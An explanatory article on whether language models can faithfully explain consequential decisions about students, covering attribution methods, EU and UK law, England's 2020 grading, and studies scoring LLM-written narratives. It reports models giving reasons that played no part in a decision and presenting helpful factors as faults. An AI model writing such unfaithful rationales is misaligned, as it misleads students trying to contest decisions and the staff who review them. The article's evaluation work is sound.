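# Can generative AI be trusted to explain consequential decisions in education, and what validation does it need?

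## What does it mean for generative AI to explain a decision about a student?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request. Its best-known form is the language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Schools and universities use language models, alongside older kinds of predictive software, in work that leads to decisions about students, such as marking exams, identifying pupils who may fail and choosing among applicants. *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026) describes a report by the American organisation Student Defense that found AI in almost every part of college operations, from admissions and hiring to teaching, and found that student protections lag behind.

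A student affected by such a decision usually wants to know the reason for it. Few teachers have time to write out reasons for every grade, and a language model can produce a fluent explanation in seconds, so using one appeals to schools. But what would make the explanation true depends on who or what made the decision, and a reader cannot tell that from the text.

### What a student stands to lose

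A decision is consequential if it can change the course of a student's education. Examples include an exam board settling a grade, a university admitting or rejecting an applicant, and a panel finding that a student cheated. Another is a school placing a student in a remedial class, often after an early warning system has flagged them. This software uses marks, attendance and similar data to estimate who is likely to fail or drop out.

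*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) counts automated scoring of important tests, early warning systems and admissions software as high-stakes, and adaptive practice platforms and automated feedback as low-stakes. EU law mostly classes the high-stakes uses as high-risk. The two groups differ in how much the student loses if the decision is wrong and how easily it can be undone. The Canadian federal government sorts its own automated decisions in a similar way. Departments that plan to automate a decision must fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels, based partly on the decision's duration and reversibility. An earlier version from the Secretariat described the bottom of the scale as reversible and brief and the top as irreversible and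 perpetual.

A poor hint from a practice app wastes a few minutes of a student's time. A wrong exam grade is more serious. An examiner can re-mark the script, but the correction may arrive after the student has lost a university place that depended on it. A school can move a student back out of a remedial class, but by then the student has missed a term of material in the ordinary class. A rejected applicant can at best try again next year. A misconduct finding may be the hardest to undo, because it stays on the record and the student has to show that something did not happen.

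The stakes depend on the decision rather than the software behind it. The same risk estimate can lead to an email offering free tutoring or to a placement that shuts a student out of advanced mathematics. Some students are also harmed without ever receiving an explanation. When an early warning system wrongly passes over a student, that student loses help and never hears of any decision. Kieser and colleagues regard missing such a student as the worst error an early warning system can make.

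### Where the language model comes in

Often the language model explains a judgement it had no part in making. A separate predictive model estimates, for example, a student's chance of failing, and an explanation method lists the factors that influenced that estimate. The language model then turns the list into a narrative, meaning prose that explains the other model's prediction. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) built a system of this type, with the language model as a "communication layer" over the technical explanation.

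*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) presents a prompt for such a narrative. The prompt describes the data and gives the three most influential inputs with a number for each, the predicted probability of a bad outcome, and the threshold at which that probability leads to the decision. It also contains personal details, including protected attributes (characteristics such as sex or race on which the law restricts unequal treatment), with a note that the prediction did not use them. So the language model can receive facts about a student that the predictive model never had.

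A narrative can be checked against the numbers it is based on. It should name the right inputs, give their direction and size correctly, and add no inputs of its own. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) sets a strict standard for explaining recommendations to enrol students in advanced mathematics. Every number in the prose has to trace back to a ledger for that student, and the language model may add interpretive remarks only from a small fixed stock of phrases. It is easy to forget to check whether the numbers themselves describe the predictive model well. If they don't, a narrative can match them perfectly and still misdescribe the model.

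In other cases, the language model makes the judgement itself. For example, it reads an essay, awards four marks out of six and gives its reasons, or rationale. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) includes a simple case. The prompt describes a 17-year-old student, including their parents' schooling, weekly study time, past failures, weekend drinking and absences. It asks for "pass or fail" first and an explanation afterwards. There is no separate record of how the model reached its verdict, and because the explanation is written after the verdict, the written reasons cannot have contributed to it.

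Testing whether a rationale explains a decision means checking it against the language model's behaviour. If the rationale cites a student's absences or a sentence in an essay, an evaluator can remove that detail, run the model again and see whether the verdict changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applies deletion tests of this sort to scores for classroom transcripts. A teacher who reads the rationale beside the essay can judge whether it gives good reasons for the score, but not whether those reasons affected it.

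A language model may also explain a decision that people made. For example, an admissions committee turns down an applicant, and an administrator gives the model the applicant's file and asks for a letter explaining why. The letter has to match the committee's actual reasons, as found in its minutes, mark sheets or members' memories. If the administrator supplies only the file and the outcome, the model will still produce reasons, but they will be guesses at what the committee thought.

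Schools can mix these arrangements. For example, an early warning system might flag a student, a head of year might confirm the placement, and a language model might draft the letter home. An accurate letter has to cover both what the prediction was based on and what, if anything, the head of year added.

### How a prediction becomes a list of reasons

Jonas is an invented sixteen-year-old student. His school uses a model to estimate each student's chance of failing the final mathematics exam from three inputs: the midterm mark, the number of visits to the mathematics help desk, and the share of homework handed in. Jonas scored 48 out of 100, went to the help desk six times and handed in 90% of his homework. The model's prediction is that he has a 54% chance of failing. The school's threshold for placing students in a remedial class is 50% or above, so Jonas goes into the class.

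The school chose the 50% threshold. If it had chosen 60%, the same 54% prediction would have left Jonas where he was, so a letter that explains the prediction but doesn't mention the threshold leaves out part of the decision.

A predictive model may combine its inputs through thousands of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction such as 54% directly from them. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workaround, post-hoc explainability, which means adding an explanation to a model after its training. One common form is an attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the prediction.

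*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that starts from the average prediction, which is what the model would give for a student it had no information about. At Jonas's school, one student in five fails, and the average prediction is also 20%. The contributions must add up to exactly the difference between 20% and 54%.

| Input | Contribution (percentage points) | Running total |
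|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average prediction | | 20% |
| Midterm mark of 48 | +24 | 44% |
| Six help-desk visits | +16 | 60% |
| 90% of homework handed in | −6 | 54% |

These contributions are averages, because an input's effect can depend on which inputs the model already has. Adding only Jonas's help-desk visits raises the prediction from 20% to 30%, or 10 points. Adding them after his midterm mark, which alone puts the prediction at 38%, raises it to 60%, or 22 points, because in this model a low mark and frequent visits together are a worse sign than the two taken separately. SHAP averages each input's effect over every order in which the three inputs could be added. The visits come before the midterm mark in half of those orders and after it in the other half, so their contribution is 16 points, midway between 10 and 22. The midterm mark's contribution is likewise 24 points, midway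 between 18 and 30. Homework lowers the prediction by 6 points in any order.

Someone has to decide what it means for the model to "have nothing" on an input. One option is to borrow values from other students and average the resulting predictions. Another is to borrow only from students who resemble Jonas on the inputs already in place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that such options agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, and low marks and help-desk visits surely are not. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If Jonas were compared with his own teaching group, where the average prediction might be 40%, the contributions would have to add up to 14 points instead of 34. Both lists of contributions would be valid, so whoever checks a narrative needs to know which comparison group was used and how the values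 were borrowed.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which calculates its numbers differently. It generates many variations of Jonas's record, with a few more marks or one fewer visit, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the variations closest to his actual record. The formula might subtract 1 point of risk for each extra mark and add 2.5 points for each extra visit. It describes the model only for cases close to Jonas's. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model behaves irregularly even among those cases, a simple formula may not describe it faithfully. Unlike SHAP's numbers, LIME's don't have to add up to the prediction.

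A counterfactual explanation replaces the list with the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome, holding every other input constant (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). If Jonas had scored 53 on the midterm, the model would have predicted 49% and he would have stayed in his ordinary class. The prediction would also have been 49% if he had visited the help desk four times instead of six. To decide which change is smaller, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each by how far students typically are from the median on that input. If that distance is 10 marks for the midterm and 2 visits for the help desk, the five-mark change counts as 0.5 and the two-visit change as 1, so the explanation is about the midterm. In raw units, two visits is the smaller change, so the explanation would be about the help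 desk.

The method can also reveal a dependence that a school would rather not find. In one worked example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test score and race. For the black students, the smallest change that would produce an average prediction includes being white. No student can act on that, but it is a very good reason to contest the prediction.

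### Faithful, plausible, correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produced the decision, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it sounds to a reader. People often conflate the two when they call an explanation "good".

Suppose Jonas's parents read in a letter that his midterm result points to gaps in algebra, that the final exam builds on algebra, and that extra support now will help him catch up. This explanation is unfaithful to the model, which had a total mark but no information about algebra. It also omits his visits to the help desk, without which he would not have crossed the threshold. Yet it is sensible and kind, and any mathematics teacher might have written it. Now suppose the letter says instead that his six visits to the help desk raised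 his estimated risk of failing. This is true of the model, but his parents would probably suspect a mistake because they would not expect asking for help to count against him. They could not tell from the wording which letter to believe.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation only approximates what the model did and always loses something, so the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. A letter that mentions the midterm and the help desk but omits the small effect of homework is still largely faithful. It would no longer be largely faithful if it omitted the help desk, because that is the factor a parent might want to dispute.

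Neither plausibility nor faithfulness settles whether the decision was correct. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right, and the same is true of faithfulness. If Jonas would have passed without the remedial class, a faithful account of his placement describes a mistake, but it is more useful to him than a soothing account. A correct decision can also come with invented reasons. Even if the model's estimates are sound, 46 of every 100 students with a predicted 54% chance of failing will pass. Whether the school should place all 100 in the remedial class depends on the class's benefits and drawbacks for them, which no description of the model can establish.

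### What an attribution leaves open about causes

The figure of +16 for the help desk means that including the student's six visits raises the model's output. It does not show that going to the help desk makes students fail. More likely, students who find the course hard go there more often and also fail more often. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, gives a similar example from simulated data. Customers who report more software bugs are more likely to renew their subscriptions, because people who need the product are more likely to report bugs and to renew. SHAP shows bug reports raising the predicted chance of renewal, even though reporting a bug has no effect on renewal in the simulation.

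Counterfactual explanations can be misread in the same way. The model would have kept Jonas in his class if he had made only four visits, but telling him to make fewer visits would be bad advice. Wachter and colleagues state openly that their method contains no causal model. It changes one input and holds the rest fixed, although a student who stopped asking for help might well score lower. They defend this partly by arguing that the method is suited to finding errors in the data. If the school typed 48 for a paper that the examiner had marked 84, Jonas could learn from the counterfactual about the midterm that he should check that score.

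Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and data even more rarely satisfy. Putting the numbers into prose increases the risk that readers will take them as causal, because everyday language is full of causal words. "Raised the model's estimate" easily becomes "put him at risk", which then leads naturally to a recommendation. To find out whether the remedial class would lower Jonas's chance of failing, the school would have to compare students who attended it with similar students who did not, ideally with places assigned by lottery.

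## What is an explanation to a student for, and what does the law require?

An explanation of a decision can help a student understand it, contest it or do better next time. It can also help a school or university check its own practice. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations for the first three purposes. An explanation that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

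### Four uses for one letter

Jonas can understand his placement in the remedial class from a sentence or two saying that his low midterm mark and frequent visits to the help desk pushed his estimated risk over the school's threshold. To contest the placement, he needs details he can check. Suppose that on three of his six recorded visits he was only returning a borrowed calculator. Even four visits would have kept him in his ordinary class, so he has a strong case, but only if the letter mentions the visits. Language models sometimes give reasons that played no part in a decision. If the letter cites gaps in algebra instead, he will probably ask for a re-mark of his midterm, the examiner will confirm the 48, and the placement will stand.

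A student may need more than the right reason to contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, a 2026 paper on contesting algorithmic decisions, argues that explanations alone do not satisfy the right to contest, and that European law arguably entitles people to further evidence. Jonas might reasonably ask how often the model is wrong about students like him, which he can't learn from an explanation of his own prediction. He also needs someone with the power to change the outcome. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which deals with AI in the public sector, calls this redress, an accessible way to have an unfair result corrected.

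To do better next time, a student needs to know what causes failure, which an attribution does not show. The most useful advice may come from a teacher who has read Jonas's midterm paper and tells him to practise algebra. This advice is fine as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the placement. A letter could include both the reason and the advice, under separate headings.

A school that wants to check its own practice has to look at all its students, including those the system did not flag. Suppose that staff send students with dyslexia to the help desk every week, and the model treats those visits as a sign of risk. The model would raise the estimated risk for each of these students, and every letter home might look reasonable. The school would see the pattern only by comparing the whole year group. To do that, it needs a record of every student's inputs, how much each input contributed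 to the estimate, and the outcome, all in a consistent format. The record can be as technical as the staff can manage. The letters are a poor substitute because a language model may word the same reason in many different ways.

### Which systems EU law treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including four in education, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples of what it considers to be inside and outside each of the four. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a presentation by Limante (2026), gives similar examples. Limante, a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office, noted that the Commission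 was still consulting on its draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems.

| Use listed in Annex III | Example inside | Example outside |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions | Software that evaluates applications to determine eligibility | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes grades for tests that count towards a final mark | A pronunciation app whose results teachers do not use for grading |
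| Assessing what level of education someone will receive or can access | A tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | Course suggestions for a student's own use, drawn from stated interests |
| Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that monitors an online exam for cheating | A plagiarism check on homework |

A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance or behaviour. Jonas's school uses a model that profiles him and chooses his class based on the result, so its system is very likely high-risk.

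Annex III covers misconduct less well. A plagiarism check on homework can lead to a misconduct finding, but it falls outside Annex III because the homework is not a test. The European Commission also exempts software that a human invigilator uses to confirm a suspicion during an online exam. This exemption is surprising because searching a student's keystrokes for signs of cheating looks a lot like profiling.

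Writing explanations is not on the high-risk list either. A language model that only drafts the letter about a decision may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even when those rules cover the system that produced the decision. The school would still be responsible for the letter's contents.

### What a student can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation,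 so Jonas would write to his school, not to the company that sold it the software.

The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already does so for some decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. A state school is more likely to rely on a law than on a contract, so its pupils' protection may depend heavily on national rules.

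Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds on them. If the organisation has made a solely automated decision about them, they can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12 requires clear and plain language, particularly in information addressed to a child.

Suppose Jonas's head of year looks at the model's estimate, talks to his teacher and then decides. The decision is no longer solely automated, and Article 86 is the relevant provision. If the head of year signs whatever the system recommends, the GDPR may still apply. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision when the organisation receiving the score relies on it heavily.

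### A customer who received the wrong explanation

The leading case on "meaningful information" is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too weak. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

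An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to the woman on each factor, and a list of other scores from the months before and after hers so that she could check its account. The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and must be able to understand which of their personal data the organisation used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the woman's real score differed from the one the company had sent her, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

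The Court wrote that the main purpose of the right to this information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and challenge it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. It also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Jonas's school could follow that suggestion by telling him that a midterm mark of 53 would have kept him in his class. But if the letter contained nothing else, he would never learn about the help-desk visits. The school must also make clear which data it used, which should prevent that omission.

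The Court ruled that a software company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It also found that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret.

### When the duties begin

The GDPR rights already apply, but most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet. These duties include managing risks, checking data quality, keeping logs, arranging human oversight and meeting accuracy standards. For the uses in Annex III, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards and the slow appointment of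 national authorities.

Systems already on the market by that date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A state school that counts as a public authority could therefore buy grading software today and use it for more than three years before the duties applied, while a private school could use the same software unchanged indefinitely.

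The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), written before the postponement, gives 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside the part of the Act that the EU postponed, which suggests that the right already exists. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed part. A school could therefore argue that it will legally have no high-risk system until December 2027, and the regulation does not settle whether that argument is correct.

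### Must the reasons be the real ones?

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 requires. An article in the law journal MediaLaws gives a narrow reading, using the example of an immigration officer who refuses a travel authorisation after searching an EU database. It concludes that the officer would most likely comply by telling the applicant that he ran the search and checked the output by hand, since Article 86 requires only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For Jonas, the equivalent would be a letter stating that the early warning system flagged him and the head of year confirmed the placement. The article calls this low requirement a serious weakness, and adds that officers are unlikely to understand how the AI affected their choices anyway. An opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, written before the Act was adopted, also predicted that Article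 86 would have limited practical effect next to the GDPR.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, takes the broad view and argues that the Court's standard in the phone contract case also applies to Article 86. On this reading, an explanation must tell people enough to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it, including the specific data used in the decision and how they led to the outcome. BEUC's argument from the purpose of the law is good. Its argument from the wording is weaker, because the GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and Article 86 does not mention logic. BEUC also asks the EU for guidelines confirming its reading, which suggests that the text alone does not confirm it.

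For solely automated decisions, the Court's phrase "actually applied" comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. For decisions with real human involvement, it is an open question whether the law requires faithfulness. But even the narrow view seems hard to reconcile with invented reasons. Gaps in algebra were not a main element of Jonas's placement, so a letter that says they were misstates the decision. The narrow view would still let the school leave out the help-desk visits, and Jonas would then be no better able to contest the placement.

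Neither view provides a way to test an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds legal grounds for requiring faithful explanations, but points out that researchers measure faithfulness in conflicting ways, so the same explanation can pass one measure and fail another. The Court did not choose between these measures, so a school that wants to prove its letters are faithful will have to pick one and defend it.

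### The United States

American students have no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. A federal privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, lets parents and adult students inspect education records and ask for corrections. If Jonas were American, his parents could use it to dispute the recorded number of help-desk visits, but not the school's judgement that he belonged in the remedial class.

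Civil rights law offers another route, because schools that take federal money may not discriminate by race, sex or disability, whether or not they use software. In December 2026, Klein (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* that the Trump administration had withdrawn the Department of Education's guidance on AI bias, issued under President Biden, along with more than 100 other guidance documents. The withdrawal does not change the civil rights statutes, since guidance only sets out how a department reads the law, but it leaves schools with less official help in working out when an AI system might break the law.

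### Who marked the work in Britain?

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, told exam boards in 2024 that AI could not be the sole marker of a student's work. In January 2026 it published a working paper on combining human and machine marking, which Jim Dickinson quotes in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). The working paper warns that people who check an AI's marks may anchor on them, and may be worse at checking than at marking the work themselves. Having the human and the machine mark separately avoids the anchoring. The working paper also concedes that the AI saves no time if a human properly reviews every answer.

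Dickinson's own argument is about universities. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, cannot consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that the university lost an essay or ignored its own rules, but not that the essay deserved a better mark. The adjudicator defines academic judgement as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, so the university's protection from complaints about marks depends on an expert having formed an opinion. The adjudicator can investigate who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact. If a model proposed a mark of 58 and a lecturer simply clicked "approve", a student could argue that no academic had judged the work.

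The adjudicator has already dealt with a related complaint, from an MBA student who claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. It accepted the marker's account of how they had marked the work over the result of a detection tool. Wonkhe notes that the marker's account will be different once AI is officially part of the process. Dickinson's argument is a prediction about future complaints, but it follows closely from the adjudicator's definition. It also gives universities a practical reason to care who writes the rationale, because if the only reasons on file came from a language model, they are poor evidence that the marker had any.

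### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic closed schools and the government cancelled exams. Teachers in England estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual then used an algorithm to standardise the grades. For larger classes, the algorithm calculated a spread of grades from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted it for the 2020 students' results in previous exams, and assigned grades in rank order. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which tended to help private schools.

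Ofqual published its grading method in a technical report of more than 300 pages on the day A-level students, mostly aged 18, received their results. Almost 40% of the A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested, and within a week the government and Ofqual replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' estimates where these were higher.

This system used a known rule rather than a language model, so a student could have received a short and fully faithful explanation: your teachers ranked you fourth in your class, and your school's past results allowed for three A grades. Many students would have understood this and been outraged, because the rule held them to the results of people who had sat the exam years before. They objected to the rule itself, and a clearer explanation would only have given them better grounds to object.

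*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring and proposes "justifiable AI" instead. To justify its grades, Ofqual would have had to defend using a school's past results to limit what its current students could achieve.

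## Does a language model report another model's prediction correctly?

Ofqual could have explained its 2020 grades by stating the rule that produced them, but Jonas's school has no such rule, only a list of contributions from SHAP. To write a letter his parents can read, the school has to have that list turned into sentences. This step can introduce errors even when every number on the list is right.

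### From the trained model to the letter

Martens and colleagues at the University of Antwerp introduced narratives based on SHAP in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), and later studies have built on their prompt. In November 2026, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, also at Antwerp, published one of these studies, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, which covers every step from the school's records to the finished text.

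The researchers used the records of 649 students on the Portuguese language course at two schools in Portugal. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 519 of the records to predict which students would fail. They left out sex, age and health because these are protected attributes. Then they ran the model on the other 130 records. For each student it flagged, they calculated SHAP values and picked out the three largest in either direction.

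The prompt for one of these students opens with the prediction and the decision, followed by a request for a narrative explaining why the student has to take remedial classes. It also contains the three inputs and their SHAP values, the predicted probability, the threshold, an explanation of SHAP, and the student's whole profile with averages for students the model did not flag. The narrative must cover the probability, the main reasons for the decision, whether each of the three inputs pushed the prediction up or down, and what the student should do next. It may not quote SHAP values, mention algorithms or exceed 250 words.

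The prompt gives the language model far more information about the student than about the prediction. It includes the values of 25 inputs but the contributions of only three, so the language model can cite many inputs that had little effect on the result. The prompt leaves out the average prediction from which SHAP starts. It also asks for advice, which SHAP values cannot provide. In a narrative about a refused loan, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended applying for a loan term closer to 18 months than to the 48 requested. The study scores this narrative as fully faithful, although nothing in the prompt shows what the predictive model would have predicted for an 18-month loan.

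### Scoring a narrative by hand

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed three scores for comparing a narrative with the numbers behind it. Value accuracy measures whether the narrative gives the student's own data correctly, such as a mark of 48. Sign accuracy measures whether it gives the right direction for each input, that is, whether the input raised or lowered the prediction. Rank accuracy measures whether it puts the inputs in the right order of importance. All three use the same formula:

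accuracy = inputs for which the narrative states the quantity correctly ÷ inputs for which it states the quantity at all

Suppose Jonas's school sends this letter: "Your midterm mark of 48 was the main reason for your placement. Your homework, at 90%, also counted against you. To a lesser degree, so did your four visits to the help desk." The true contributions were +24 points for the midterm, +16 for six visits and −6 for homework.

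| Input | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm mark | 48: right | Raised the risk: right | First: right |
| Help-desk visits | Four, not six: wrong | Raised the risk: right | Third, not second: wrong |
| Homework | 90%: right | Raised the risk: wrong | Second, not third: wrong |
| Accuracy | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Rank accuracy looks worst partly because one swap counts as two errors. If the letter had said "several" visits instead of giving a number, that value would not have been counted, and value accuracy would have been 2 of 2. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a missing value as correct instead, so its scoring is slightly more lenient than that of the other two studies.

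The formula gives every error the same weight, regardless of how it affects the student. Because of the reversed direction, Jonas might spend the term worrying about homework that had helped him. The wrong number of visits is arguably worse. With four visits, the model would have put him at 49%, below the threshold, so the letter describes a student who should not be in the remedial class.

The three scores cover only the inputs' values, directions and order, so some errors do not affect them. The scores would stay the same if the letter added that his midterm showed gaps in algebra, or if it gave a wrong average for other students.

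Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers use a second language model, the extractor, to fill in a form with the values, directions and ranks it finds in each narrative. The extractor does this without access to the correct answers. An ordinary program then compares the form with the original numbers. The Antwerp researchers checked 100 of their extractor's forms by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

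### What the Antwerp study found

Van den Bulck and colleagues used four public datasets. Two concern education. One is the Portuguese student records, and the other covers American law students, including whether they passed the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. The remaining two cover loan applications in 1970s Germany and employees of private companies in Saudi Arabia. From each dataset, the researchers took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and paired each prediction with a hypothetical decision. A student predicted to fail had to take remedial classes, and an applicant predicted to fail the bar exam did not get into law school.

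Five language models then wrote narratives about these 400 people. The table gives the results for the two education datasets when the prompt included the protected attributes.

| Language model | Student: value | Student: sign | Student: rank | Law: value | Law: sign | Law: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 99.5% | 91.7% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
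| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 95.3% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 93.0% | 71.0% | 57.3% | 99.5% | 89.2% | 71.3% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral AI) | 93.5% | 72.1% | 63.0% | 93.7% | 92.8% | 78.3% |

All five models copied values well, and every narrative about a student or law applicant stated the predicted probability correctly. The models differed much more on directions, with sign accuracy on the student data ranging from 97.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.0% for GPT-4o mini. In 82% of the rank errors across all four datasets, the model gave the right three inputs in the wrong order.

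More expensive models were generally more accurate, and the two most expensive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, did best. Some models were already old when the researchers ran them in October 2026. The version of GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and that of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The researchers expect faithfulness to keep improving, and newer models may well do better than any in the table. However, a school that wants to keep student data on its own computers may have to use a small model such as Ministral, and small models made the most errors in this study.

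A sign accuracy of 97.7% is a share of individual reasons, and the share of letters containing an error can be higher than the share of reasons that are wrong. One hundred narratives about three inputs each contain 300 directions, of which about seven were wrong. If wrong directions always came three to a narrative, 2.3% of narratives would contain an error. If no narrative had more than one, 6.9% would. A school that sent 200 such letters should therefore expect between 5 and 14 of them to reverse at least one reason. At GPT-4o mini's sign accuracy of 71%, the same calculation gives between 29% and 87% of narratives.

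Language models also make errors in values and ranks. In their experiments, He and Martens started with the worst of four batches, which contained 100 narratives by a DeepSeek model, each about four inputs. On average, these narratives reported 99.0% of values, 95.8% of directions and 90.0% of ranks correctly, but 31 of the 100 contained at least one error.

People make such mistakes too. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had members of their research team write 60 narratives from the same kind of table. The extractor flagged eight, seven of which contained a real mistake or a sentence too ambiguous to score. The human writers' sign accuracy was about 97%, slightly below the 98% of GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger model at the time. So a school would not avoid the problem by having staff write the letters, though a person who writes ten letters a week can check each one.

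### Strengths that became faults

In 86% of the wrong directions in the Antwerp study, the narrative presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision. The researchers call such a statement a plausible falsehood, because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. The two small models made this error on 51% to 59% of helpful inputs, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

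The student data were especially likely to produce these errors because the researchers set the threshold at a 10% predicted risk of failing, to get enough flagged students for their statistics. The predictive model flagged 100 of the 130 students, many of whom were doing well. For a third of the flagged students, the three most influential inputs had all lowered the predicted risk. The researchers then asked the language model to explain why these students had to take remedial classes, but gave it only contributions that counted against that decision.

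Mistral Large and Ministral often described students' strengths as faults. For example, the narratives for some students who had never failed a class mentioned "challenges in the past".

A true explanation was possible. Marta, an invented student, attends a school where the average predicted risk is 24%. Her record of passing every class lowers her predicted risk by 5 points, her good attendance by 3 and her plans for university by 2. The other 22 inputs together raise it by 1 point, which leaves her at 15%. Her letter could say: "The model estimates your risk of failing at 15%. The three factors that mattered most all lowered this estimate. You are in the class because the school places every student at 10% or above, and most students are above that line." A language model could have written nearly all of this from the Antwerp prompt, which included the probability, the threshold and whether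 each of the three factors raised or lowered the estimate. Marta might still find the decision strange, but she would know to question the threshold.

Few schools would send three quarters of their students to remedial classes, so the student figures may exaggerate how often this happens in practice. In the law data, where the threshold was 50%, every model's sign accuracy was higher. But a school anxious not to miss anyone has a good reason to choose a low threshold, and lowering it will flag more students like Marta.

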